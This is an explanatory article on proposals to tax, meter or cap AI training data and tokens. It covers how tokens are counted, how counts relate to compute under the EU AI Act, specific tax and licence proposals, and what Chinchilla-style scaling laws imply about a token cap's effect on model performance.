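# Limits on training data and tokens as a way to slow the growth of AI capabilities

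## What a limit on training data would count

A limit on training data would restrict how much data a developer may use to train an AI model, so that models' abilities grow more slowly. The idea mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Developers count that text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and a few proposals would tax, meter or cap those tokens.

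Training a model takes three inputs, which BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, lists as data, algorithms (the instructions by which a model processes the data) and compute (the chips and, by extension, the arithmetic they perform). One reason for a government to limit these inputs, rather than penalise harm after it happens as most regulation does, is that some harms may be too large to remedy afterwards. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues make this argument about compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, with catastrophic and national security risks in mind. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make a similar case for data in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They argue that because bigger models need more data and the supply of good public text is finite, controlling access could keep development from outrunning society's ability to manage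 the risks. Data is hard to count, however, and they acknowledge that it is also hard to control, because one party's use leaves it intact for everyone else and copies cost almost nothing.

### From a sentence to a training step

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with an ID number. In the sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing," the common words tend to stay whole, while a rarer word such as "hedgehog" may be split into two or three pieces. The developer builds the vocabulary beforehand, typically by taking a large sample of text and repeatedly merging the neighbouring symbols that most often occur together, until the list reaches a chosen length. *TokSuite* (2025), a set of 14 models that differ only in their tokenisers, includes vocabularies from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

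The model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. At each position in the sentence, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose that after "a hedgehog knows one big" it gives "thing" a probability of 25 per cent. The error on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, here 1.39; at 90 per cent it would be 0.11. The loss is the average of these errors over all tokens, and lower is better. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 100,000 entries, the loss therefore starts at about 11.5 and falls during training.

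All of that is the forward pass. A backward pass then calculates which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, and the training program makes those changes. That completes one training step, though a real step covers a batch of thousands or millions of tokens rather than a single sentence.

Pretraining repeats the step over trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training then shapes the result. It includes fine-tuning, often on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever scored well. Many developers now add a mid-training stage between the two, using a smaller, more selective dataset. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gathers the figures for two small open models. SmolLM3 took 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in mid-training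 and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training; for Olmo 3 7B the figures were 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion. Post-training makes up less than 1 per cent of the total for both models, so a cap on total tokens would apply almost entirely to pretraining and mid-training. The proportions may well differ at the largest developers, which mostly don't publish these numbers.

An epoch is one full pass over a dataset, and developers often train for several. Training tokens can therefore be counted in two ways. Unique tokens are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once regardless of the number of epochs. Every occurrence of a word in the dataset counts separately, so if "the" occurs a billion times, it adds a billion unique tokens. Tokens processed are all the tokens that pass through the model during training, including repeats from additional epochs.

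### Tokens and compute

Tokens processed, together with the size of the model, very nearly determine how much arithmetic a training run takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four, which gives the 6. N counts only active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the rest add almost no computation for that token.

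If a developer runs 2 trillion unique tokens four times through a model with 100 billion active parameters, D is 8 trillion, and C is 6 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹², or 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little under half the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act places extra obligations on a developer. The European Commission (2025) gives the same approximation in its guidelines on the Act. According to PPC Land, a trade news site that quotes the guidelines, the Commission sets thresholds in compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily.

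Under a compute limit, then, a developer can trade parameters against tokens as it likes. A data limit caps the number of training tokens, D, but still lets the developer raise the number of parameters, N. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from N and D, can be used to estimate how much of the lost performance a bigger model can recover.

### Four quantities a limit could fix

A rule about "data" could limit the number of unique tokens, the number of tokens processed, the data throughput (tokens processed per unit of time) or the amount of a particular kind of data. Suppose the imaginary developer's run takes 80 days and processes 100 billion tokens a day. The table shows one way to bring the run within each kind of limit.

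| Limit | Unique tokens | Epochs | Tokens processed | Days | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 trillion | 4 | 8 trillion | 80 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion unique tokens | 1 trillion | 8 | 8 trillion | 80 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 trillion tokens processed | 2 trillion | 2 | 4 trillion | 40 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 billion tokens processed a day | 2 trillion | 4 | 8 trillion | 400 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
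| 50 billion unique tokens of computer code | 2 trillion | 4 | 8 trillion | 80 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

Under the cap on unique tokens, the developer discards half its text and repeats the rest twice as often, so it uses exactly as much compute as before but trains on less varied text. The cap on tokens processed does not restrict variety. The developer may run 2 trillion tokens through the model twice, or find another 2 trillion and run all 4 trillion once. In either case, it can return to its original compute by doubling the parameters to 200 billion.

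A throughput limit delays this model by 320 days but doesn't rule out any model. Its effect depends largely on whether it applies to each training run or to the developer as a whole. A per-run limit lets a company train ten models at once, each at the permitted speed, whereas under a company-wide limit, test runs and abandoned experiments count against the same allowance as the main model. The cap on code would affect what the model is good at, but it changes none of the totals because the developer can replace the missing code with other text.

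The number of tokens processed in training can be far larger than the number of unique tokens. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of "Model G", a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens processed. A cap of 100 billion unique tokens would not have affected Model G, while a cap of 5 trillion tokens processed would have stopped its training about halfway. Another example, "Model F", has 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. The compute estimates for the two models are close (1.5 × 10²³ and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP), so compute alone would not show that Model G was trained on so little text.

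### Why two honest counts can differ

Even after a regulator has chosen which quantity to limit, two developers with the same documents can report different numbers. The fox and hedgehog sentence comes from *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026), which counts it as 18 tokens for Meta's first Llama models, 15 for Llama 3 and 16 for Llama 4. The paper compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text and found that characters per token varied between tokenisers by roughly 20 to 50 per cent on most kinds, and by 100 per cent on digits and emojis. Digits vary so much partly because tokenisers split them by different rules. Some cut "1337" into "133" and "7", as *TokSuite* notes, and others give every digit its own token. The common rule of thumb that a token is three quarters of a word does not help much, because that ratio varies too. Roberts and colleagues measured about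 0.6 words per token for DeepSeek and Mistral on the 10,000 most frequent English words, well over 0.75 for Claude and Gemini on the top 5,000, and 0.35 to 0.45 on words drawn at random from a dictionary database.

Some of this averages out over a large mixed dataset. Schaeffer and Koyejo use a set of models whose builders trained the same network design on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. The token count ranged from 9.0 to 10.5 billion, a spread of about 17 per cent. Those builders had no cap to get around, but a developer under a token cap would have good reason to choose long tokens. An existing method, SuperBPE, merges across word boundaries, so a whole phrase can be a single token. Schaeffer and Koyejo's figures for two tokenisers with 200,000 entries each imply that SuperBPE saves about 50 tokens per 1,000 bytes of English. At the usual four characters per token, that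 text would need 250 tokens, so perhaps a quarter more text would fit under the same cap.

A regulator could close most of that gap by requiring everyone to count with the same reference tokeniser. Or it could count bytes, which don't depend on the tokeniser. A byte count would still be biased, because in UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three. These problems don't seem serious enough to rule out a limit. The European Commission already accepts estimates of training compute with an error margin of 30 per cent, and a count made with a reference tokeniser should have a smaller error.

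Images and audio are harder to count because they have no natural unit in common with text. Models commonly cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so the count depends on the patch size. An image 1,024 pixels square makes 4,096 tokens with 16-pixel patches and 1,024 tokens with 32-pixel patches. An hour of video is 3,600 images at one frame per second and 86,400 at 24. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the form on which developers must describe their training data under the AI Act, uses separate units without converting between them: tokens for text, a number of images, and hours for audio and video. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports 17 trillion text tokens for its Apertus 1.5 models, names the tokeniser used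 to count them, and gives separate ranges for images and audio. Separate units work well enough for disclosure, but a cap would need either an exchange rate or a ceiling for each medium. If only text were capped, developers could turn to video.

The biggest discrepancies come from counting at different stages of data preparation. Developers filter junk out of raw web text, remove duplicates and then sample from what remains. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, shows how much the sampling step can leave out. For mid-training, the developers assembled a pool of 2.19 trillion tokens and used about 100 billion of them. The largest part of the pool was 1.32 trillion tokens of better-quality web pages, from which they took 22.4 billion, or one token in 59. A limit on the data a developer holds and a limit on the data it trains on would differ here by a factor of more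 than twenty, far more than the difference between tokenisers. Deduplication also raises a question of definition, since the same news report on fifty websites could count as one document or fifty, and a near-copy with a new headline could count as a duplicate or as a new document.

In its template, the European Commission measures data after pre-processing and before training. On a plain reading, that leaves out repeated passes over the same data. Model G would then count as 61 billion tokens in the template and 10 trillion in the compute estimate, and both figures would be correct under the same law. The template's bands for text are also very wide: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. Of 11 entries that Maynard collected on a personal blog, six were in the top band and five were in the middle one, which spans a factor of ten thousand.

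Some tokens are hard to classify under any definition. The Swiss National AI Institute applied no loss to about one in fifty of its pretraining tokens, so that its models would not memorise long passages word for word. The model uses those tokens to predict what follows, but it never learns to predict them. Synthetic data, which is text that a model has written for use in training, is also hard to count. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100 unless the data is publicly accessible. It doesn't count the compute for failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. A token limit would need rules for the same cases, and under the ordinary definition of a training token, only the 10 samples would count.

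## Proposals to tax, meter or cap training data

The most detailed plan for slowing AI through its training data is a tax that Joshua Sammet and William Wale proposed in 2023, at an AI governance hackathon held by the AI safety organisation Apart Research. They wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, because they feared that a race to build it could produce systems nobody controls. Their proposal is a Pigouvian tax, like a carbon tax, meant mainly to make a harmful activity expensive and only secondarily to raise revenue.

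Sammet and Wale also wanted to spare harmless research. A flat fee per byte would fall heavily on someone who counts the commonest words on the internet, or on a hospital that trains a model on its scans, though neither brings AGI any closer. They therefore multiply the amount of data by the size of the model:

Tax = F(P, D₂) − F(P, D₁)

F(P, D) = max(r × P × D − E, 0)

P is the number of parameters in the final model and D is the amount of training data in bytes. D₁ is the data the model had already trained on, and D₂ is the total after the new training. The rate r, in dollars, depends on the type of data, and E is an exemption for small projects. Sammet and Wale call E the "cap", but the formula sets no upper limit on data. Their general version lets a government choose functions to apply to P and D, and they recommend the simplest choice, which is to use both numbers unchanged.

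The subtraction deals with further training. A company that trains a model on 10 terabytes and later adds 2 more pays for 10 the first time and 2 the second, and it gets the exemption only once. Sammet and Wale also offer a shortcut, applying F to the new data alone, but this works only if the exemption is zero. With a $1 million exemption, a company could split a billion-dollar run into 1,000 stages and owe nothing, because each stage would fall within the exemption. Under the full formula, it would owe $999 million.

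To show what the tax might cost, they took ChatGPT as their example, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, and supposed that the government wanted $1 billion and allowed no exemption. The rate is then

r = 10⁹ ÷ (1.75 × 10¹¹ × 4.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte.

They estimate that that tax would be 200 times the cost of the training run. They also apply the same rate to a small model that detects skin cancer in photographs, which has 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of training data. The tax on this model would be $0.73. They add that it should be even lower, because images take up more bytes than text and should be taxed at a lower rate.

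### What the data tax would really fall on

The 45-terabyte figure is almost certainly for raw web text before filtering. At about four bytes per token, 45 terabytes would make 11 trillion tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the leading models of early 2025 at around 15 trillion, and GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model in the example, came out in 2020 and is very unlikely to have trained on nearly as much. The difference matters for setting the rate. If 1 terabyte was left after filtering, and the government set the rate using the raw text but charged for the filtered text, it would collect $22 million rather than $1 billion. To collect the full billion, it would need a rate 45 times higher, and the skin-cancer model would owe $33.

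Parameters multiplied by data is also very close to a measure of compute, since C ≈ 6 × N × D. If the developer uses each token once, the proposed rate works out at roughly $85 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP. The tax differs from a compute tax when a developer repeats its data, because the tax formula counts the size of the dataset but not the number of epochs. Of the European Commission's two examples with similar compute, Model F would owe about $15 million, while Model G, which repeats a small dataset many times, would owe about $81,000. A government could remove this difference by charging for every pass over the data, but the result would more or less be a compute tax, and taxing compute directly would avoid having to decide which bytes count as training data.

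The parameter count also causes problems. The formula counts all of a model's parameters, so the charge per FLOP would be higher for a model that uses only a fraction of them for each token than for an ordinary one. It also applies the final parameter count to data from earlier stages. Suppose a developer trains a model of 1.75 billion parameters on 45 terabytes and owes $10 million. It then enlarges the model to 175 billion parameters, trains it on another 4.5 terabytes and owes another $100 million. The total of $110 million is a tenth of what it would have owed for training the large model on all the data. The developer's gain would depend on how well the enlarged model keeps what the small one learned.

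Sammet and Wale also considered whether the tax would keep working as AI methods improve. One option was a formula in which the charge rises much faster than the size of the model, so that dangerous models become unaffordable while smaller ones go almost untaxed. A government would then have to know fairly precisely how large a dangerous model is. If it set the charge at $1 trillion for the number of parameters it expected AGI to need, someone might find a way to build AGI with half as many. A charge proportional to model size would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but under a steep enough formula it might fall by a factor of a million.

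### Objections to the data tax

One commenter on the proposal thought that the comparison with carbon taxes does not hold. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so it makes sense to charge each of them the same. In AI, the commenter argued, the first company to train a new generation of model adds most of the risk, and companies that follow with similar or weaker models add less. The commenter suggested charging only for models near the state of the art, such as those with at least 30 per cent of the leading model's parameters. The commenter added that, because there are probably fewer than five serious contenders to build AGI, requiring them to get permission from an international body might be simpler still. The authors replied that they had been thinking along similar lines.

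The objection seems right about old models. Another GPT-3 would add almost no danger now but would still cost its developer the full billion. The objection is less convincing about close rivals, since a company with a competitor just behind it has more reason to hurry.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could enforce the tax, because carbon taxes have never spread worldwide, a company could rent servers in a country without a data tax, and a developer could train several smaller models and combine them into a large one. The authors asked for evidence that this last method would work, because they suspected that a model has to be large during training to learn complicated things. Their formula also partly addresses this loophole, since training ten models of a tenth the size, each on all the data, would incur the same total tax as training one large model. The tax would fall only if each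 model trained on a fraction of the data.

The more serious problem is that companies could move abroad to avoid the tax. Sammet and Wale proposed that companies keep usage logs from their servers for at least a year, and that an international organisation, perhaps under the United Nations, oversee the tax. These measures could work among countries that join, but they would do little about a country that stays out to attract the business.

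They also hoped to win support from people with other complaints about AI. Some artists and writers object that companies train on their work without paying, privacy campaigners object to the use of personal data, and many workers fear for their jobs. A data tax would make training more expensive, and the revenue could fund retraining or a basic income. But none of it would go to the people whose work or personal details are in the data. Copyright campaigners would probably prefer licence fees, and someone who never agreed to the use of their medical records is unlikely to be satisfied by a tax on those records.

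### Token taxes on the use of AI

Two other discussions of "token taxes" concern inference, the stage at which a finished model processes tokens for its users. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends research on a surcharge at the point of sale. At a 10 per cent rate, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The surcharge is meant to replace revenue that governments may lose as AI displaces workers, and to let countries where people use the AI collect a share of the tax, even if the servers are elsewhere.

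The proposed tax is designed to avoid slowing AI development. It would exempt sales between businesses so that it doesn't discourage investment, and its proponents rate its risk to innovation as low, compared with high for a tax on FLOP. A government that wanted to slow AI down would therefore have reason to prefer the FLOP tax.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero rejects a tax on tokens used at deployment as a way to slow AI progress. He argues that catastrophic misuse and loss of control come mostly from models becoming more capable, and much less from more people using them, so a tax on use is poorly targeted at these risks. He accepts that it would have some indirect effect, since companies fund research partly from revenue. The tax is better suited to addressing job losses, but a flat rate would also hit AI that helps workers without replacing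 them.

Calero's own proposal is more of a challenge to a tax on training tokens than the points above, which don't count against one. He would limit the compute that each company uses for all its research and development, with a progressive tax below a hard cap, and add a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop. His reason is that final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, though he notes that this figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year. Most of the rest goes to experiments, which companies use to find better algorithms. Under the Sammet and Wale tax, many of those experiments would be small enough to be exempt, so companies could keep learning how to get more out of every token they paid for.

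Calero also gives a rule for choosing between a tax and a cap. If harm rises smoothly with the thing a government wants to limit, a tax is better because it lets the most valuable uses continue and prices out the rest. If harm jumps at some point, a cap is better because a government can't easily find the tax rate that keeps everyone below that point. Sammet and Wale worried about AGI escaping control, which looks more like a jump, so by this rule they should have preferred a cap. A tax also weakens as companies become willing to pay more for training.

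He also warns that short pauses may gain little, because chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and developers can catch up quickly when it ends. A data limit would have a similar problem, since a company could keep collecting text while the limit lasted and train on all of it afterwards.

### Reporting large or sensitive datasets

A government could also use data to decide which developers to watch. Caputo proposes this as a fallback for laws that rely on training compute. He was writing when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. He reasoned that if this shortage became the main constraint on progress, regulators could focus on data as they now focus on chips.

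He describes two kinds of rule. Under the first, a company would have to tell the government if it planned to train on more than a specified amount of data, or on particularly sensitive data, and the resulting model's capabilities would have to be tested. Models specialised for biological research might face stricter requirements. Under the second, the government or a private body would hold certain sensitive data and give access only to vetted researchers, ideally with some way of tracing leaks.

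Caputo does not say how much data should trigger a report. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens of text, the top band of the European Commission's disclosure template, would have covered about half the entries in Maynard's collection. It would have missed any small model with a dangerous speciality, which is presumably why Caputo includes sensitive data as a separate trigger.

He doubts that data will be the main obstacle to progress, especially if synthetic data works well, and he expects rules on data to matter mostly where a risky capability depends on a specialised source. His doubt challenges the central argument for a data limit, because data is a good point of control only while it is scarce, and scarcity gives companies a strong reason to find substitutes. He also worries that a limit that works can entrench the companies that already have the data.

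*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) cites Caputo to support a related idea. In its model, extra scale brings smaller and smaller gains, so developers with modest budgets end up close to the leaders. Limits on total compute might then fail to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and regulators might have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead. But extra data also brings diminishing returns, so a limit on the amount of data could fail for the same reason.

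### Rules on what the data contains

Hausenloy and colleagues offer the widest range of proposals. They survey ten mechanisms that others have tried or explored and develop five more, though their introduction gives the total as 16. The ten include restricting access to dangerous datasets, making web scrapers name their sources, watermarking text written by models, and checking which data a developer used. The five new ones are canary tokens (hidden markers that show when someone has trained on protected text), mandatory filtering of harmful material, mandatory reporting of datasets, better dataset security, and identity checks on data vendors' customers.

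They would introduce the five measures in stages. Markers would come first, to show how much unauthorised use there is, followed by reporting and identity checks, and then by filtering and security rules if those are needed.

None of the proposed mechanisms limits how much data a developer may use, although their proponents hope to restrain scaling. Most deal with what the data contains, where it came from or who can access it. A developer could comply with all of them and still double its training set every year, provided the new text was harmless and properly acquired. The reporting requirement comes closest to a limit. Developers above some threshold would have to disclose the size, sources and composition of their datasets to a government auditor, and a regulator would need that information before it could set a cap.

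Their claim that data requirements grow roughly in line with compute also needs correcting. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, state the usual finding more precisely: as compute grows, the best model size and the best dataset size grow in equal proportion. Because compute depends on the two multiplied together, data grows only with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more data. A regulator that raised a token threshold tenfold would therefore allow for models with a hundred times the compute.

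Gupta and colleagues want regulators to look at datasets as well as models, because a model's size alone is a poor guide to what it can do. In one example, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. They also point out that large models can memorise and reproduce unusual items, even when those items are a negligible share of the training data. This is a problem for any limit on the quantity of data, because a developer could halve its dataset and still keep the few documents that matter most.

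They mainly propose using existing laws. Rules on personal information, classified material and child sexual abuse images could apply to training data, so that a model never learns what the law forbids people to share. They also outline a test, still under development, to estimate whether a model's performance on a task depends more on its size or on its data. The developer would then either reduce the number of parameters or remove particular data. This could shrink the dataset but would not set a general cap. They concede that nobody has settled what counts as a single "data point", and that existing policies refer to "large" amounts of data without giving a number, which leaves companies room to argue that they are exempt.

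*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025), a later article by one of the same researchers, moves further from limits on quantity. It proposes ratings like those on video games, which would tell users what a model is suited to. Developers would disclose their data's subject areas, sources, biases and age, and auditors would check the ratings against real use. Before using a model in rural Africa, a hospital could see that the model had been trained mostly on North American records. This is a sensible way to prevent unsuitable uses, but it has almost nothing to do with slowing AI down. A developer might even collect more data to earn a better rating.

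### Metered licences and hard ceilings

The proposal closest to a token meter is in Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, mainly through controls on AI chips. These chips can contain security features that tie them to approved software. Whoever controls the licences could then permit a certain amount of training or inference, measured in time, FLOP "or possibly tokens", after which the user would need new permission. If each licence covered only a small amount, the controller could stop a model by not renewing its licence.

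This kind of meter would count tokens processed, including repeats. If each licence covered 100 billion tokens, the imaginary developer from the previous section would need 80 of them, one for each day of its run. The controller could limit throughput by issuing one licence every five days, or cap the total by stopping after 40.

Tokens would be harder to meter than FLOP. A chip performs arithmetic, and the software determines which operations belong to one token. A token meter would therefore have to depend on trusted software or a reliable description of the model, whereas counting operations requires much less information about what the chip is doing.

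Aguirre proposes hard limits on compute, capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The first cap would hardly limit data for a model of ordinary size. A developer could process nearly 1,700 trillion tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters before reaching it, while an estimate that Caputo cites puts the world's total stock of training text at around 300 trillion tokens.

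*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, also proposes limits on compute. Its plan comes from a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025), under which countries would ban training above a compute threshold, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research into more capable AI, since better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute still allowed.

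None of these proposals includes a hard ceiling on training tokens. A government that wanted one could borrow the design of the compute caps. Calero suggests caps that rise over time at a controlled rate, and a token cap could rise in the same way, for instance by 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 58 per cent) a year.

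## How a token limit bounds performance under scaling laws

The best technical argument for a hard ceiling on tokens is that a bigger model can make up for missing data only up to a point. It rests on a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a curve that predicts the final loss from those two numbers:

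L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "a hedgehog knows one big", for example, a writer might continue with "thing" or "secret". The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by learning from a finite sample of text in a finite number of steps. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

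If a law fixes D, the third term stops shrinking. The developer can still push the second term towards zero by adding parameters, but the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues reported (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the third term is about 0.160 at 1.5 trillion tokens and 0.084 at 15 trillion.

### Which constants to believe

Those constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they read it off a published chart, taking each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The printed formula fitted these 240 points badly. One reason was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The other was that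 the fitting program mistakenly averaged errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and its data term is much smaller: 0.073 at 1.5 trillion tokens and 0.032 at 15 trillion. The unrounded original constants fall in between, at 0.139 and 0.072. The refit is probably the best of the three. It implies that a developer should use around 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, while their own formula implies about 70.

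The table gives the predicted loss for several models under a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens, and for one model with ten times as much data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.932 | 1.970 |
| 750 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.887 | 1.926 |
| 7.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1.867 | 1.907 |
| Infinitely many | 1.5 trillion | 1.850 | 1.891 |
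| 750 billion | 15 trillion | 1.811 | 1.884 |

With either set of constants, an infinitely large model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens does worse than a 750-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. This is the best example for advocates of a cap, but in the refit the gap is only 0.006 before rounding, far smaller than the uncertainty in the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with extremely little data for their size. When they include them, β rises to 0.452 and the infinite model does better by about 0.012. They trust that version less because the standard error on B is then about five times B. Every version of the formula has a floor, but its height isn't known very precisely.

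The floor also limits how much data a bigger model can replace. In the refit, an infinitely large model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens performs about as well as a 590-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion. Unlimited parameters are therefore equivalent to at most eight times the data, or about 60 times the compute of the best ordinary run on 1.5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research institute where Besiroglu and colleagues worked, found a similar limit with the original formula. If data ran out at 300 trillion tokens, it found, growing the model alone could bring gains equivalent to up to about 100 times more compute before they levelled off.

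No developer can train an infinite model, so a comparison at fixed compute is more practical. The 750-billion-parameter run in the table takes 6.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the cap, a developer could use the same compute to train a 7.5-trillion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens, and its loss in the refit would be 1.907 instead of 1.884. An uncapped developer could reach 1.907 with about a fifth of the compute. With the original constants, it could match the capped model's loss with about a thirteenth. At fixed compute, a tenfold cut in tokens would thus raise loss about as much as a fivefold to thirteenfold cut in compute would without the cap. The capped model would also take about ten times as much compute to run.

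### What the floor takes for granted

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on less than one full pass of their data, so D is both the number of unique tokens and the number of tokens processed. The floor applies fairly directly to a cap on tokens processed. A cap on unique tokens would let the developer repeat text, which recovers some of the lost performance.

The constants are also specific to one mixture of text. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their formula, had about half as much error per byte on computer code as on ordinary web pages. Better text might lower the penalty for having little of it. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with higher-quality data.

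The assumption most likely to fail is that training methods stay the same. Hoffmann and colleagues urged future developers to raise the exponents, which would make every extra token and parameter worth more. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* cites earlier research showing that better algorithms have increased the effective amount of data by far more than the effective number of parameters. This is a problem for a token cap, because past progress has mostly substituted for data, the input the cap restricts. If new methods made each token worth twice as much every year, a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens would work like a cap of 15 trillion after a little over three years.

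The formula covers pretraining only. Reinforcement learning and other post-training can improve a model's abilities without lowering its loss on web text, and they use few tokens by comparison.

The formula's shape is also in some doubt. It adds the two penalties separately, so a shortage of data adds the same penalty for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative in which the two penalties interact. On one large collection of training runs, the alternative cut prediction error from 1.48 to 0.47 for models larger than those in the fit, and from 1.98 to 0.88 for runs with more tokens. But the two formulas did about equally well (2.46 against 2.32) on runs far outside the fitted range in both model size and tokens, and an infinitely large model is even further outside that range in size.

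### Compute-optimal training and overtraining

For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. The compute-optimal choice gives the lowest loss. Before 2022, developers followed earlier work that recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an older model. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

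A regulator who had set a token cap in 2021 would have relied on the earlier rule and expected the cap to do little harm to performance. The later rule seems sturdier, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it survives sizeable changes to the underlying data. But the exact ratio of tokens to parameters is still uncertain at large scale. Besiroglu and colleagues find that for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter fits their results. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the optimal dataset would therefore be between 8 trillion and 26 trillion tokens, so a cap of 15 trillion could be above or below the optimum.

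Most developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) attributes this to the cost of running the finished model, which is lower for a smaller model. This practice, called overtraining, gives a slightly higher loss for the same training compute but saves money on every answer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta used about 143 tokens per parameter for its first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 286 for its successor, and 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Using a simple model of costs and revenues, Epoch AI estimates that a ratio 100 times the compute-optimal one could sometimes maximise a developer's profit.

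### Who would feel a cap

A token cap would constrain small, overtrained models first. Llama 3 8B used 15 trillion tokens and about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the same compute, a compute-optimal model would have about 77 billion parameters and need 1.5 trillion tokens. A cap of 1.5 trillion tokens would barely affect that model but would cut Llama 3 8B's training data by nine tenths.

Cutting the data from 15 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion raises the loss by 0.042 in the refit for small and large models alike, because the formula adds the penalties for limited model size and limited data separately. But larger models have to grow more to offset that increase. An 8-billion-parameter model could do so by growing to about 18 billion parameters, while a 70-billion-parameter model would have to grow to about 550 billion. A model that already had more than roughly 480 billion parameters could not offset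 the increase at any size.

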